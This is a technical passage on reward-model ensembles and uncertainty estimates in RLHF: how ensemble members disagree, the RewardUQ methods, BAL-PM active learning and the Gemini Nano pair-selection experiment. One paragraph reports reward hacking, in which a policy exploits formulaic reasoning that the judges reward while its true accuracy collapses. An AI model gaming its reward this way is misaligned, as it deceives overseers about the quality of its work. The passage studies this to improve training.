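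These differences survive fine-tuning. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons, then had them score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments, and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. Active learning usually involves far fewer labels, so members from different families would probably still disagree about many answers, though some of that disagreement would be over matters of taste, where neither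 side is wrong.

Separately pretrained members would also agree on some mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. All five preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer with an admission of doubt. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they also favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them. Disagreement within an ensemble of the five could therefore expose a length bias, but all five would still penalise hedging. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes coincide more when the models are individually accurate, as well as when they share a developer or an architecture.

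Mixed ensembles seem to bring modest gains in accuracy. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, adding a member with a different backbone raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. That member was also trained only on text, which may explain part of the gain. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 solutions to maths problems. The ensemble's picks were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. Their data do not allow a comparison of same-family and mixed-family ensembles.

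In the hardest test of a mixed ensemble, separate pretraining did not prevent the members from sharing an error. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy on school maths problems without giving it the answers. Four language models from separate families judged whether each solution was correct, and the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes" was the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the judges scored highly. One of the four judges was the policy itself, and none was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the result applies only loosely to reward-model ensembles. In another run, showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

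### The comparisons that disagreement passes over

A shared error does more harm when the ensemble also chooses what to label. Suppose 2% of the comparisons in a pool pair a list with a better prose answer, and every member gives the list a 90% chance of winning. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons would include about 20 of these, and their labels would correct the members quickly because each would contradict a confident prediction. But because the members agree on these comparisons, the variance and mutual-information rules would select none of them until every comparison with some disagreement had been labelled. The error could therefore persist even after the developer had bought many labels.

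This may partly explain why disagreement tracked error so loosely in Gleave and Irving's test, where all the members shared one pretrained model. Separate pretraining should reveal some of those hidden errors, and the best-of-N results suggest that the added disagreement reflects real mistakes. But neither the 2023 experiments nor the later ones with mixed families used an ensemble to choose comparisons for labelling, so they did not test the second half of the 2022 conjecture, that more diverse members would make active learning work. A developer who relies on disagreement could set aside part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen comparisons, which can expose an error even when every member makes it.

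## A 2026 comparison of ways to build and score uncertainty estimates

Few developers can pretrain five language models for an ensemble, so most need a way to get several different scores from a single pretrained model with little extra compute. Researchers who used uncertainty to choose labels or restrain a policy had usually adopted one method without comparing it with others, so when results were disappointing, either the use of uncertainty or just the estimate could have been at fault. In February 2026 a group at ETH Zurich published *RewardUQ*, which tests four methods on the same data with the same measures.

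### Four ways to get a spread from one model

The simplest method freezes the backbone and trains many small heads on its output. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a network with two layers of 128 units. On a backbone that outputs 4,096 numbers, such a head has about half a million weights, so all 20 add about 11 million, roughly 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The backbone processes each response once, and every head works from the same list of numbers. The mean of the K heads' scores serves as the reward, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

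r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1) )

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the backbone as well. It freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, whereas an adapter of rank 16, the size used in the study, has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072. Eight members therefore need little extra memory. They need much more computation, because each adapter changes what the backbone calculates, so every response must pass through it eight times. The formulas for the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

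The third method turns one trained model into an ensemble using dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal numbers to zero. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the model gives a slightly different score each time, and 20 random patterns give 20 scores to average. The study applies this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Dropout acts just before the last layer, so the patterns can share most of the calculation, but scoring a response also requires the reference model, which is the policy before DPO training. All 20 patterns use the same trained weights, and the spread of the scores depends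 partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

A Bayesian linear head needs no members. It computes the score as a weighted sum of the backbone's numbers, r = θ · z, and then works out how far the labelled data pin down the weights θ. It starts from a bell-shaped prior over the weights and approximates what remains plausible after training by another bell curve, centred on the best fit. The uncertainty is

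u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the labelled pairs

The matrix H records the directions in which labelled pairs differ, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose z has two numbers, λ is 1, and people labelled 99 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

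The full version of this approximation gives more weight to pairs whose predicted probability is near 0.5. Those weights change whenever θ changes, so *RewardUQ* leaves them out. Each new label then adds a single term to H, and the uncertainty depends on which pairs people have labelled but not on which responses they chose.

| Method | What varies | Members | Passes through the backbone per response | Largest model tested |
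|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | Head | 20 | 1 | 32 billion |
| LoRA adapters | Adapter and head | 8 | 8 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | Numbers set to zero | 20 patterns | 1, plus the reference model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 32 billion |

The Bayesian head also has the advantage that its uncertainty comes from a formula rather than a small sample. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that if the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from K of them has a relative error of about √(2/(K − 1)). That is 71% for five members, 53% for eight and 32% for twenty. A rule that picks the comparisons with the highest estimated variance will therefore pick some whose estimates are high by chance.

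All four methods save money by sharing most of the network, and an earlier experiment suggests roughly how much sharing hurts performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built ensembles of three from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Three separate reward models need about 21 billion parameters, three linear heads on one shared backbone need only a few thousand more than 7 billion, and adapters fall in between. In best-of-N sampling with up to 200 candidates, every ensemble did better than a single reward model. Adapters did about as well as separate models, and linear heads did less well. In reinforcement learning, the team could not load three separate models at once, and adapters did best by a small amount. On a benchmark of two-turn questions, adapters averaged 4.35 and linear heads 4.20,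 each plus or minus about 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adapters performed poorly on a backbone not yet trained to predict rewards, so they first had to fine-tune the whole backbone on part of the comparisons.

### Keeping heads apart and scores centred

Small heads on a frozen backbone receive the same inputs and the same labels, so almost nothing separates them except their random starting weights. *RewardUQ* trains each head with two additions to the usual loss:

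loss = preference loss + a · (distance of the head's weights from their starting values) + b · (penalty on scores far from zero)

The first addition pulls each head's weights towards their starting values, which keeps the heads different where the labels don't determine the weights. Suppose one of the backbone's numbers indicates whether an answer contains computer code, and no labelled pair differs in that respect. The labels then give no information about the weight on that number. If three heads start with weights of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the pull keeps them there, and the heads will disagree about the first pair in which only one answer contains code. The more common penalty in machine learning, which pulls weights towards zero, would have brought all three weights to the same value, and the heads would have agreed about code without any evidence. Where the labels do give information about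 a weight, the preference loss outweighs the pull and the heads' weights move closer together.

The second addition is the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues also used, which prevents an arbitrary constant added to all of one head's scores from being counted as disagreement. If one head scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, the standard deviation of each response's score is 7.07, although both heads give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred. The penalty moves both heads' scores to 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation falls to zero.

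Neither addition was always necessary. When the researchers tuned the settings separately for ten starting models, the best value of a was zero for two models and the best value of b was zero for three.

### Ten heads with the same training

Heads that share a backbone can differ widely even without these additions. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained Google's Gemma-2B with a single linear head on a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that the first stage took 51 hours on four graphics processors and the second took 7 hours. The ten-headed model took up 9.34 gigabytes of storage, while ten complete models would have taken up about 90.

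They tested the heads on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for evaluating reward models, and computed the variance of the ten scores for each preferred response. This variance ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in each of the four categories tested. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, which is large on a scale where a lead of 2.20 implies a 90% chance of being preferred. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially from head to head, so the heads differed by more than constant offsets.

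It is less clear that this spread measures a lack of data. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the preference loss normally has a single minimum, so ten fully trained heads would differ only by a constant. Banerjee and colleagues stopped after half a pass through the data, or 2,060 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001, that many steps can move a weight by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the random values such a layer usually starts from. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the random start. The pull in *RewardUQ* preserves starting differences where the labels are uninformative, whereas stopping early preserves them everywhere.

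The benchmark results fit this reading. Banerjee and Gopalan report that the ensemble was right on 95.6% of ordinary chat comparisons but 44.5% of difficult ones, which is worse than guessing. Its median variance was above 3 even on the ordinary comparisons.

The spread may still have been useful in training a policy. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, in the ordinary way and another 80 with a KL penalty multiplied by each response's variance. This limits how far the policy moves where the heads disagree. A larger reward model rated 29% of the ordinary policies below the starting model, compared with 5% of the others. But if the variances were as large during this training as on the benchmark, multiplying by them also made the penalty at least three times as strong, and a stronger penalty alone might have prevented some of those failures.

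### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

The code for *RewardUQ* returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. The bounds are r̄ ± βu, where β sets the width of the interval. The study evaluates these predictions in two ways.

Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match what happened. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of wins, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. For example, a bin with an average prediction of 0.7 and a win share of 0.6 has a gap of 0.1. The expected bound calibration error does the same for the bounds but counts only violations, such as when responses win more often than their upper bound allows.

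The other evaluation asks whether the model is confident on the right comparisons. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Take 1,000 comparisons, of which the reward model gets 800 right:

| | Confident | Not confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The confident-true rate is 300/1,000 = 0.30, and the confident-false rate is 20/1,000 = 0.02. The ranking score combines them with the accuracy, here 0.80:

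score = confident-true rate / [accuracy + α(1 − accuracy)] − confident-false rate / [(1 − accuracy) + α · accuracy]

With α = 0.2, the value used in the study, the score is 0.30/0.84 − 0.02/0.36 = 0.357 − 0.056, or about 0.30. When α is 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy alone does not raise the score. When α is 1, the score is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate.

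The score rises when a model is confident about the predictions it gets right, but it also rises when the model is confident more often. If the 320 confident predictions had been picked at random, 256 would have been right and 64 wrong, and the score would have dropped to 0.13. A model with the same accuracy and zero-width intervals would be confident about every prediction, with 800 right and 200 wrong, and would score 0.40. That is higher than the score of the model in the table, although the zero-width intervals give no information about which predictions to doubt.

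To guard against overconfidence, the researchers first discard settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01. The model with zero-width intervals could still pass if its calibration error were below 0.02. Its bounds equal its predictions and the study counts every pair in both orders, so its bound error is exactly half its calibration error. A high ranking score therefore shows that a reward model is accurate and confident, but it is only partial evidence that the model's uncertainty is informative.

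### Results from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

The researchers started with general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also used Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that the company Skywork had already tuned as reward models, using about 26 million comparisons. They trained on each of three datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested on RewardBench.

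No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian head led in most, but small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Part of the Bayesian head's lead may come from the choice of β, which was 0.5 for that method and 2 for small heads and dropout. This choice directly affects how many predictions count as confident, though equal values would not have been fair either, because the methods' uncertainties are on different scales.

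The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that freeze the backbone, small heads and the Bayesian head. These methods can only reweight the backbone's features, and they did much better when the backbone came from a model already tuned for reward prediction. On plain Qwen 3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, whose training also changes the backbone. Earlier studies had mostly built frozen-backbone ensembles on general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated how well such ensembles can perform.

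Larger models brought diminishing gains. They were generally more accurate, but their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident mistakes decreased. The methods hardly differed in calibration, with calibration errors mostly below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small heads on the plain 32-billion-parameter model, where bound error rose sharply.

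Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results, using a different test, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward models predicted numerical ratings instead of the outcomes of comparisons. The researchers ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured the mean squared error on the more certain half. If the uncertainty estimates carried no information, this error should be no lower than the error on a random half.

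| Half of the test set | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Most certain under dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Most certain under an ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |

The ensemble had half the error of dropout on UltraFeedback but a larger error on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues' own method, which predicts a range of ratings, did better than both on all three datasets. The drop in error exaggerates how much the estimates helped, because the "certain" responses also had more uniform ratings. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble cut the squared error by 68%, but the predictions explained only 63% of the variation in ratings, up from 56%.

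### From better estimates to fewer labels

*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates but deliberately does not test their use. The researchers did not choose any comparisons for labelling or train a policy on the rewards, so the results cannot show which method saves labels. Good calibration is only weak evidence that a method would save labels, because Gleave and Irving's ensemble was also well calibrated, yet disagreement among its members correlated only weakly with its errors.

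The confidence measure also treats the two responses separately, whereas a selection rule needs the uncertainty of the difference between them. In the earlier example with two numbers, responses with z = (1, 1) and z′ = (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1, because no labelled pair has differed in the second number. These two responses don't differ in it either, so the uncertainty of their difference, found by putting z − z′ = (1, 0) into the same formula, is only 0.1. A rule that added up the separate uncertainties would send this pair to a labeller, even though the label would give no information about the second number.

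The amount of training data matters too. Even the smallest of the three datasets had about 15 times as many labels as Gleave and Irving's program revealed in 2022. An estimate that works well after 62,000 comparisons may be poor after the first thousand, when developers would most like to rely on it. The starting models that helped most had already learned from 26 million comparisons before the study began. A frozen backbone would probably do worse in specialised fields that have no such model, which are also where labels are likely to be scarcest.

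## Avoiding redundant comparisons: the BAL-PM experiment

*RewardUQ* left open whether an ensemble on a frozen backbone can save labels. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) had already tested one in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, using the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving. Choosing comparisons by disagreement alone again did no better than random choice. Their combined rule, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), adds a term that spreads the labels over different posts, and it needed about a third fewer labels.

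### How a batch fills up with near-copies

The Reddit pool has 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so an average post appears in six or seven comparisons. If the ensemble members disagree about one comparison for a post, they will probably disagree about the others. The BALD rule picks the comparisons with the highest mutual information but doesn't account for this overlap, so it puts near-duplicates in the same batch.

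The four members from the first section show how much this wastes. They gave a comparison probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the mutual information was 0.280. If a batch contains three comparisons that all get these same probabilities, BALD scores them at 0.840 in total. But the first label shifts weight towards the members that predicted it, so the second adds only 0.150 on average and the third 0.098, which brings the actual total to 0.528. Repeats still add some information because labels are noisy.

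*BatchBALD* measured the effect of redundancy on handwritten digits. BALD needed 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the ordinary dataset and 300 when the pool contained four noisy repetitions of it. The paper's method, which values the batch as a whole, needed 100 in both cases. But calculating the exact joint value requires considering every possible combination of labels, and 320 comparisons have 2³²⁰ combinations. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) reports that the method took one minute to choose five images and 30 minutes to choose ten. Methods for choosing diverse batches of preference queries have existed since 2018, but as Kaufmann and colleagues note, researchers rarely use them because they take too much computation.

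### Disagreement plus spread

BAL-PM avoids the joint calculation by checking how many similar prompts it has already chosen. One pass through the backbone produces two vectors, one at the end of the prompt and one at the end of the response. The backbone stays frozen, so the researchers computed these vectors once, before the experiment.

The ensemble members are small networks with two hidden layers, of 2,048 and 256 units. Each scores both responses from the second kind of list. The first term of the rule, U, is the mutual information of the members' predictions, the same quantity that BALD uses. The second term uses only the prompt's list:

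S(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

To find D(x), the program measures the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not, and doubles it. Unusual posts therefore have a large D(x). The count n(x) is the number of comparisons already chosen whose prompts lie within that k-th-neighbour distance of x. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and ψ(n + 1) is larger than ψ(n) by exactly 1/n. BAL-PM picks the comparison with the highest value of

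U + β · S(x)

The researchers set k to 13, d to 1 and β to 0.01. With these values, the first chosen neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033.

S comes from a formula for estimating the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they spread through the feature space. In that formula, d is the number of dimensions, which would be 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter backbone. With d that large, a prompt would be penalised very little for having a chosen neighbour. The researchers instead treated d as a setting to tune and found that small values often worked better. S therefore acts as a penalty on crowding and no longer estimates the entropy.

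A simpler estimator measures distances only among the prompts already chosen, which are too few early on to show where posts cluster. On Reddit, measuring distances in the whole pool instead reduced the number of labels needed by about 20%.

Each round starts by training a new ensemble on all the labels so far and computing U for every comparison left in the pool. The program picks the comparison with the highest score, then raises n by one for every prompt that has the new pick in its neighbourhood. It repeats these two steps until it has 320 comparisons, then reveals their labels. Within a batch only the counts change, and updating them takes very little computation.

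The numbers in this example are invented. Five candidates each have a different prompt, but the first three prompts are nearly identical, and these three have the highest disagreement. D(x) is 1 for every prompt, so its logarithm is zero.

| Candidate | Subject of the post | U | Score at the start | Score after picking 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving in with a girlfriend | 0.060 | 0.066 | – |
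| 2 | Moving in with a boyfriend | 0.059 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 3 | Moving in with a partner | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| 4 | A broken cable box | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 5 | Training for a race | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

For a batch of three, BALD picks candidates 1, 2 and 3. BAL-PM also starts with candidate 1, but picking it lowers the scores of 2 and 3, so BAL-PM then picks 4 and 5. If candidate 5 had a U of only 0.045, its score would be 0.051 and BAL-PM would pick candidate 2 instead, even though it is a near-copy of candidate 1, because the members disagree about it enough.

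### A third fewer labels

The experiment ran for 75 rounds, or 24,000 labels, with five random seeds. As in 2022, the program revealed existing human labels on request. The researchers evaluated each ensemble by its average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. This is a finer measure than accuracy, because predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 for the chosen summary both count as correct but have log-likelihoods of −0.11 and −0.51.

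On the Reddit test set, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice with the 7-billion-parameter backbone, and 31% to 33% fewer with the 70- and 140-billion-parameter backbones. BALD had no advantage over random choice at any of these sizes. A third of 24,000 labels is 8,000, which would take about 670 hours to collect at Gleave and Irving's figure of five minutes per comparison.

The researchers also tested the ensembles on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, though all the training labels came from Reddit. BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random choice, and BALD also did better than random choice. Such percentages can make a small improvement look large, because once extra labels barely help, a slight gain in log-likelihood takes thousands more, and the Reddit curve does seem to flatten. With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM did as well as an ensemble trained on all 92,858. Random choice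 would have achieved most of that saving, because if BAL-PM needs a third fewer labels, random choice would have needed about 36,000.

BAL-PM spread its choices across different posts, as intended. Nearly every batch had no repeated posts until it began to run out of new ones. In a BALD batch, only about 70% of the posts were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times. Random choice seldom repeats a post within a batch, but over the whole run it repeats posts more and more often.

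Removing either term made the results worse. Without the spread term, the rule is BALD, so the saving in labels on Reddit disappears. Without the disagreement term, the rule covers many kinds of post but doesn't account for what the ensemble has yet to learn. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explain why even coverage can waste labels. In their example, a learner must find the sign of d quantities, all equal to 1 except one that equals a small number ε. Reducing every uncertainty equally takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while concentrating on the doubtful sign takes about d + 1/ε². With ten quantities and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 labels against 110, leaving out constants and logarithms.

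BAL-PM did much worse when it used total entropy instead of mutual information to measure uncertainty, presumably because it then favoured pairs on which people disagree. In datasets like these, two labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

Adding randomness to BALD reduces redundancy with less computation. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) proposed three versions that sample candidates at random but favour those with high scores. On repeated digits, they clearly beat ordinary BALD and roughly matched *BatchBALD*. BAL-PM outperformed all three on both sets of summaries.

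The comparison with random choice was not entirely even, because Melo and colleagues tuned β, k and d on a validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, and random choice has no such settings to tune. That set contained more labels than the experiment itself revealed. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) objects to added diversity terms for this reason, since someone collecting labels for the first time has no data for tuning them. However, BAL-PM still performed well when β was about ten times larger or smaller, and the same value worked with all three backbones.

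### Why the result differs from 2022

Both experiments used the same pool and test set, but much else had changed.

| | 2022 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 417 million parameters, fine-tuned for each member | 7 to 140 billion parameters, frozen and shared |
| Choice | Best of 16 random candidates, one at a time | Best 320 in the whole pool |
| Labels | 4,096 | 24,000 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
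| Rule | Variance of the probabilities | Mutual information plus prompt spread |

Melo and colleagues partly blame redundant batches for the variance rule's failure in 2022, but this explanation doesn't fit the 2022 design well. Gleave and Irving's program made its 320 choices from 5,120 randomly drawn candidates, or about one for every three posts in the pool, so it had little opportunity to choose the same post ten times. Redundancy better explains why BALD did badly in 2024.

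BALD had the same larger backbone, bigger budget and finer measure as BAL-PM but gained nothing on Reddit, so those changes were not enough by themselves. The spread term produced the saving in this setup. But BALD did improve on random choice for news summaries, where the 2022 rules had not, so at least one of the other changes probably helped too. Better features are a plausible candidate. Neither team applied the 2022 procedure, which takes the best of 16 random candidates, to the new frozen features. That test would show whether disagreement works without a spread term when redundancy is low.

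The result also weakens the conjecture that members must come from separate pretraining runs. BAL-PM's members all share one backbone, yet removing their disagreement from the rule made it worse. Separate pretraining might help further, but it evidently isn't needed to save labels.

### Different prompts and different comparisons

The spread term doesn't depend on the responses, so two comparisons of the same post count as neighbours even if one pair of summaries differs in accuracy and the other in length. A batch could also contain 320 different posts in which every pair of summaries differs mainly in length. The prompts would be diverse, but the labels would be redundant because each would mainly record a preference about length.

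Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measured diversity in the comparisons themselves. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, starts from the difference z − z′ between the numbers that describe the two responses in the reward model's last hidden layer. It looks for a batch with a large value of

determinant of the sum of p(1 − p)(z − z′)(z − z′)ᵀ over the batch

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Suppose z has two numbers and p is 0.5 for both comparisons in a batch. If both differences are (1, 0), the determinant is zero. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.0625. The factor p(1 − p) also steers the rule away from pairs with an obvious winner.

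The researchers tested eight rules, not including BAL-PM, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with existing reward models as simulated labellers. D-optimality and a variant that also counts earlier labels performed best and were the most stable. Smaller batches helped both of these rules, but the others showed no clear trend with batch size. If redundancy within batches had been the main problem for the other rules, smaller batches should have helped them too, so the diagnosis from the Reddit summaries may not apply everywhere.

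### From better predictions to a better policy

Melo and colleagues did not train a language model on the ensemble's scores. They argue that a higher log-likelihood should lead to a better policy, and support this with a toy problem in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. The responses that the preference model selected by best-of-N sampling had a higher win rate as the model's log-likelihood rose. But the toy problem deliberately leaves out the difficulties of real training. A language model can move towards responses unlike any in the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with nearly equal test accuracy can differ in which of those responses they favour.

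Shen and colleagues came closer to testing this by using each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. Their two leading rules again did best. However, the simulated labeller also judged the chosen responses, and the researchers did not train a policy. Zhao and Jun still list as an open question how a better reward model affects the final language model.

BAL-PM's preference for unusual prompts could also become a weakness outside a curated dataset. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may get high spread scores if the backbone scatters them across its feature space. The experiment hardly tested this risk, because the Reddit pool consists of real posts that earlier researchers had selected for summarising. A pool of raw user messages would contain far more gibberish, and BAL-PM could spend part of the labelling budget on it.

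## The 2024 Gemini Nano experiment: choosing between fresh responses

Like Gleave and Irving's 2022 program, BAL-PM chose from comparisons already collected. Gleave and Irving suspected that this restriction hid part of the benefit of selecting comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), removed the restriction. Their program generated 100 responses to each prompt and picked two for a labeller to compare. With the best selection rule, it needed about a tenth as many labels as with random pairs.

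### One hundred candidates for every prompt

Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated the responses. Its frozen backbone also supplied the features for the reward models. The ensemble consisted of ten heads on that backbone, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. As in *RewardUQ*, each head was regularised towards its starting weights to keep the heads different. The team tried several ensemble sizes and found little improvement beyond ten heads.

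In each round, the program drew 32 prompts at random from an Anthropic dataset of requests for help, generated 100 responses to each, and sent one pair per prompt to the labeller. It added the 32 labels to a store that held only the latest 3,200, then trained the heads on random samples from the store. It used the updated heads to choose the pairs for the next round.

The labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It agreed with people on 75.5% of held-out comparisons about helpfulness. For each pair, it computed a Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the first response and drew the label at random with that probability. Two labels for the same pair would match 62% of the time on average, about the same rate as if each label had a 75% chance of favouring the same response.

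The team measured progress using best-of-100 sampling on 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the trained reward model scored 100 Gemini Nano responses, and the simulated labeller gave the probability that the highest-scoring one would be preferred to a single ordinary response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The team averaged its results over five random seeds.

A hundred responses form 4,950 possible pairs, so the program had far more comparisons to choose from than the 16 in each of Gleave and Irving's draws. It didn't choose the prompts, which were drawn at random. The random draw probably helped, because it made a batch unlikely to fill up with comparisons about the same subject, as BALD's batches had on the Reddit summaries.

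### Four rules for picking the pair

Passive sampling, the usual practice in RLHF, takes two different responses at random from the language model. It serves as the random baseline.

Boltzmann selection favours responses with high predicted rewards. It uses a single reward model with one head, so it has no estimate of uncertainty. Each candidate gets a probability of

exp(r / τ) / (sum of exp(r / τ) over all 100 candidates)

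and the program draws two candidates without replacement. The temperature τ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Between two candidates with scores of 1 and 0, the better one has a 73% chance of coming first when τ is 1, and a chance above 99.99% when τ is 0.1. At very high temperatures the rule turns into passive sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and got the best results from low ones, which in effect compare the two highest-scoring responses.

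Infomax is essentially the variance rule from 2017 and 2022, applied to every pair of candidates. Each member m uses the Bradley-Terry formula, here in an equivalent form, to predict the probability that response y beats response y′:

p_m = exp(r_m(y)) / [exp(r_m(y)) + exp(r_m(y′))]

The program picks the pair for which p_m varies most across the members. The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper leaves out the exponentials. This must be a mistake, because scores of 3 and −1 would then give a "probability" of 1.5. The exponentials appear in both the paper's training loss and the same rule in a successor, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026).

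Double Thompson sampling builds on a method from 1933 for making good choices while still learning which ones are good. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes the principle as drawing one statistically plausible hypothesis and acting as if it were true. With an ensemble, this means picking a random member and choosing the response it scores highest. Different draws can lead to different choices until every member scores the same response highest.

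A comparison needs two responses, so Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, proposed drawing twice, once for each response. The 2024 version draws a reward model from the ensemble and selects the response that model scores highest. It then keeps drawing until a model scores a different response highest. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

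Wu and Liu's original method also discards options that have probably lost, and they show that it can get stuck without this step. In their example, one option narrowly beats all the others, including a runner-up that always beats the rest. The method may keep choosing the runner-up because the runner-up wins by larger margins. The 2024 version omits the step, but Bradley-Terry scores rule this example out. If one response only narrowly beats another, their scores are nearly equal, so both have about the same chance against any third response.

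The following example uses invented scores to show how infomax and double Thompson sampling can pick different pairs. Three ensemble members score four candidate responses to one prompt.

| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula turns these scores into a probability for each pair. The last column gives the sample variance, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by one less than the number of members.

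| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.071 |
| A beats C | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| A beats D | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| B beats C | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.016 |
| B beats D | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| C beats D | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.145 |

Infomax picks C and D, because the members' predictions differ most for that pair. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B. Members 1 and 3 score A highest and member 2 scores B highest, so whichever member is drawn first, the program keeps drawing until it has both A and B.

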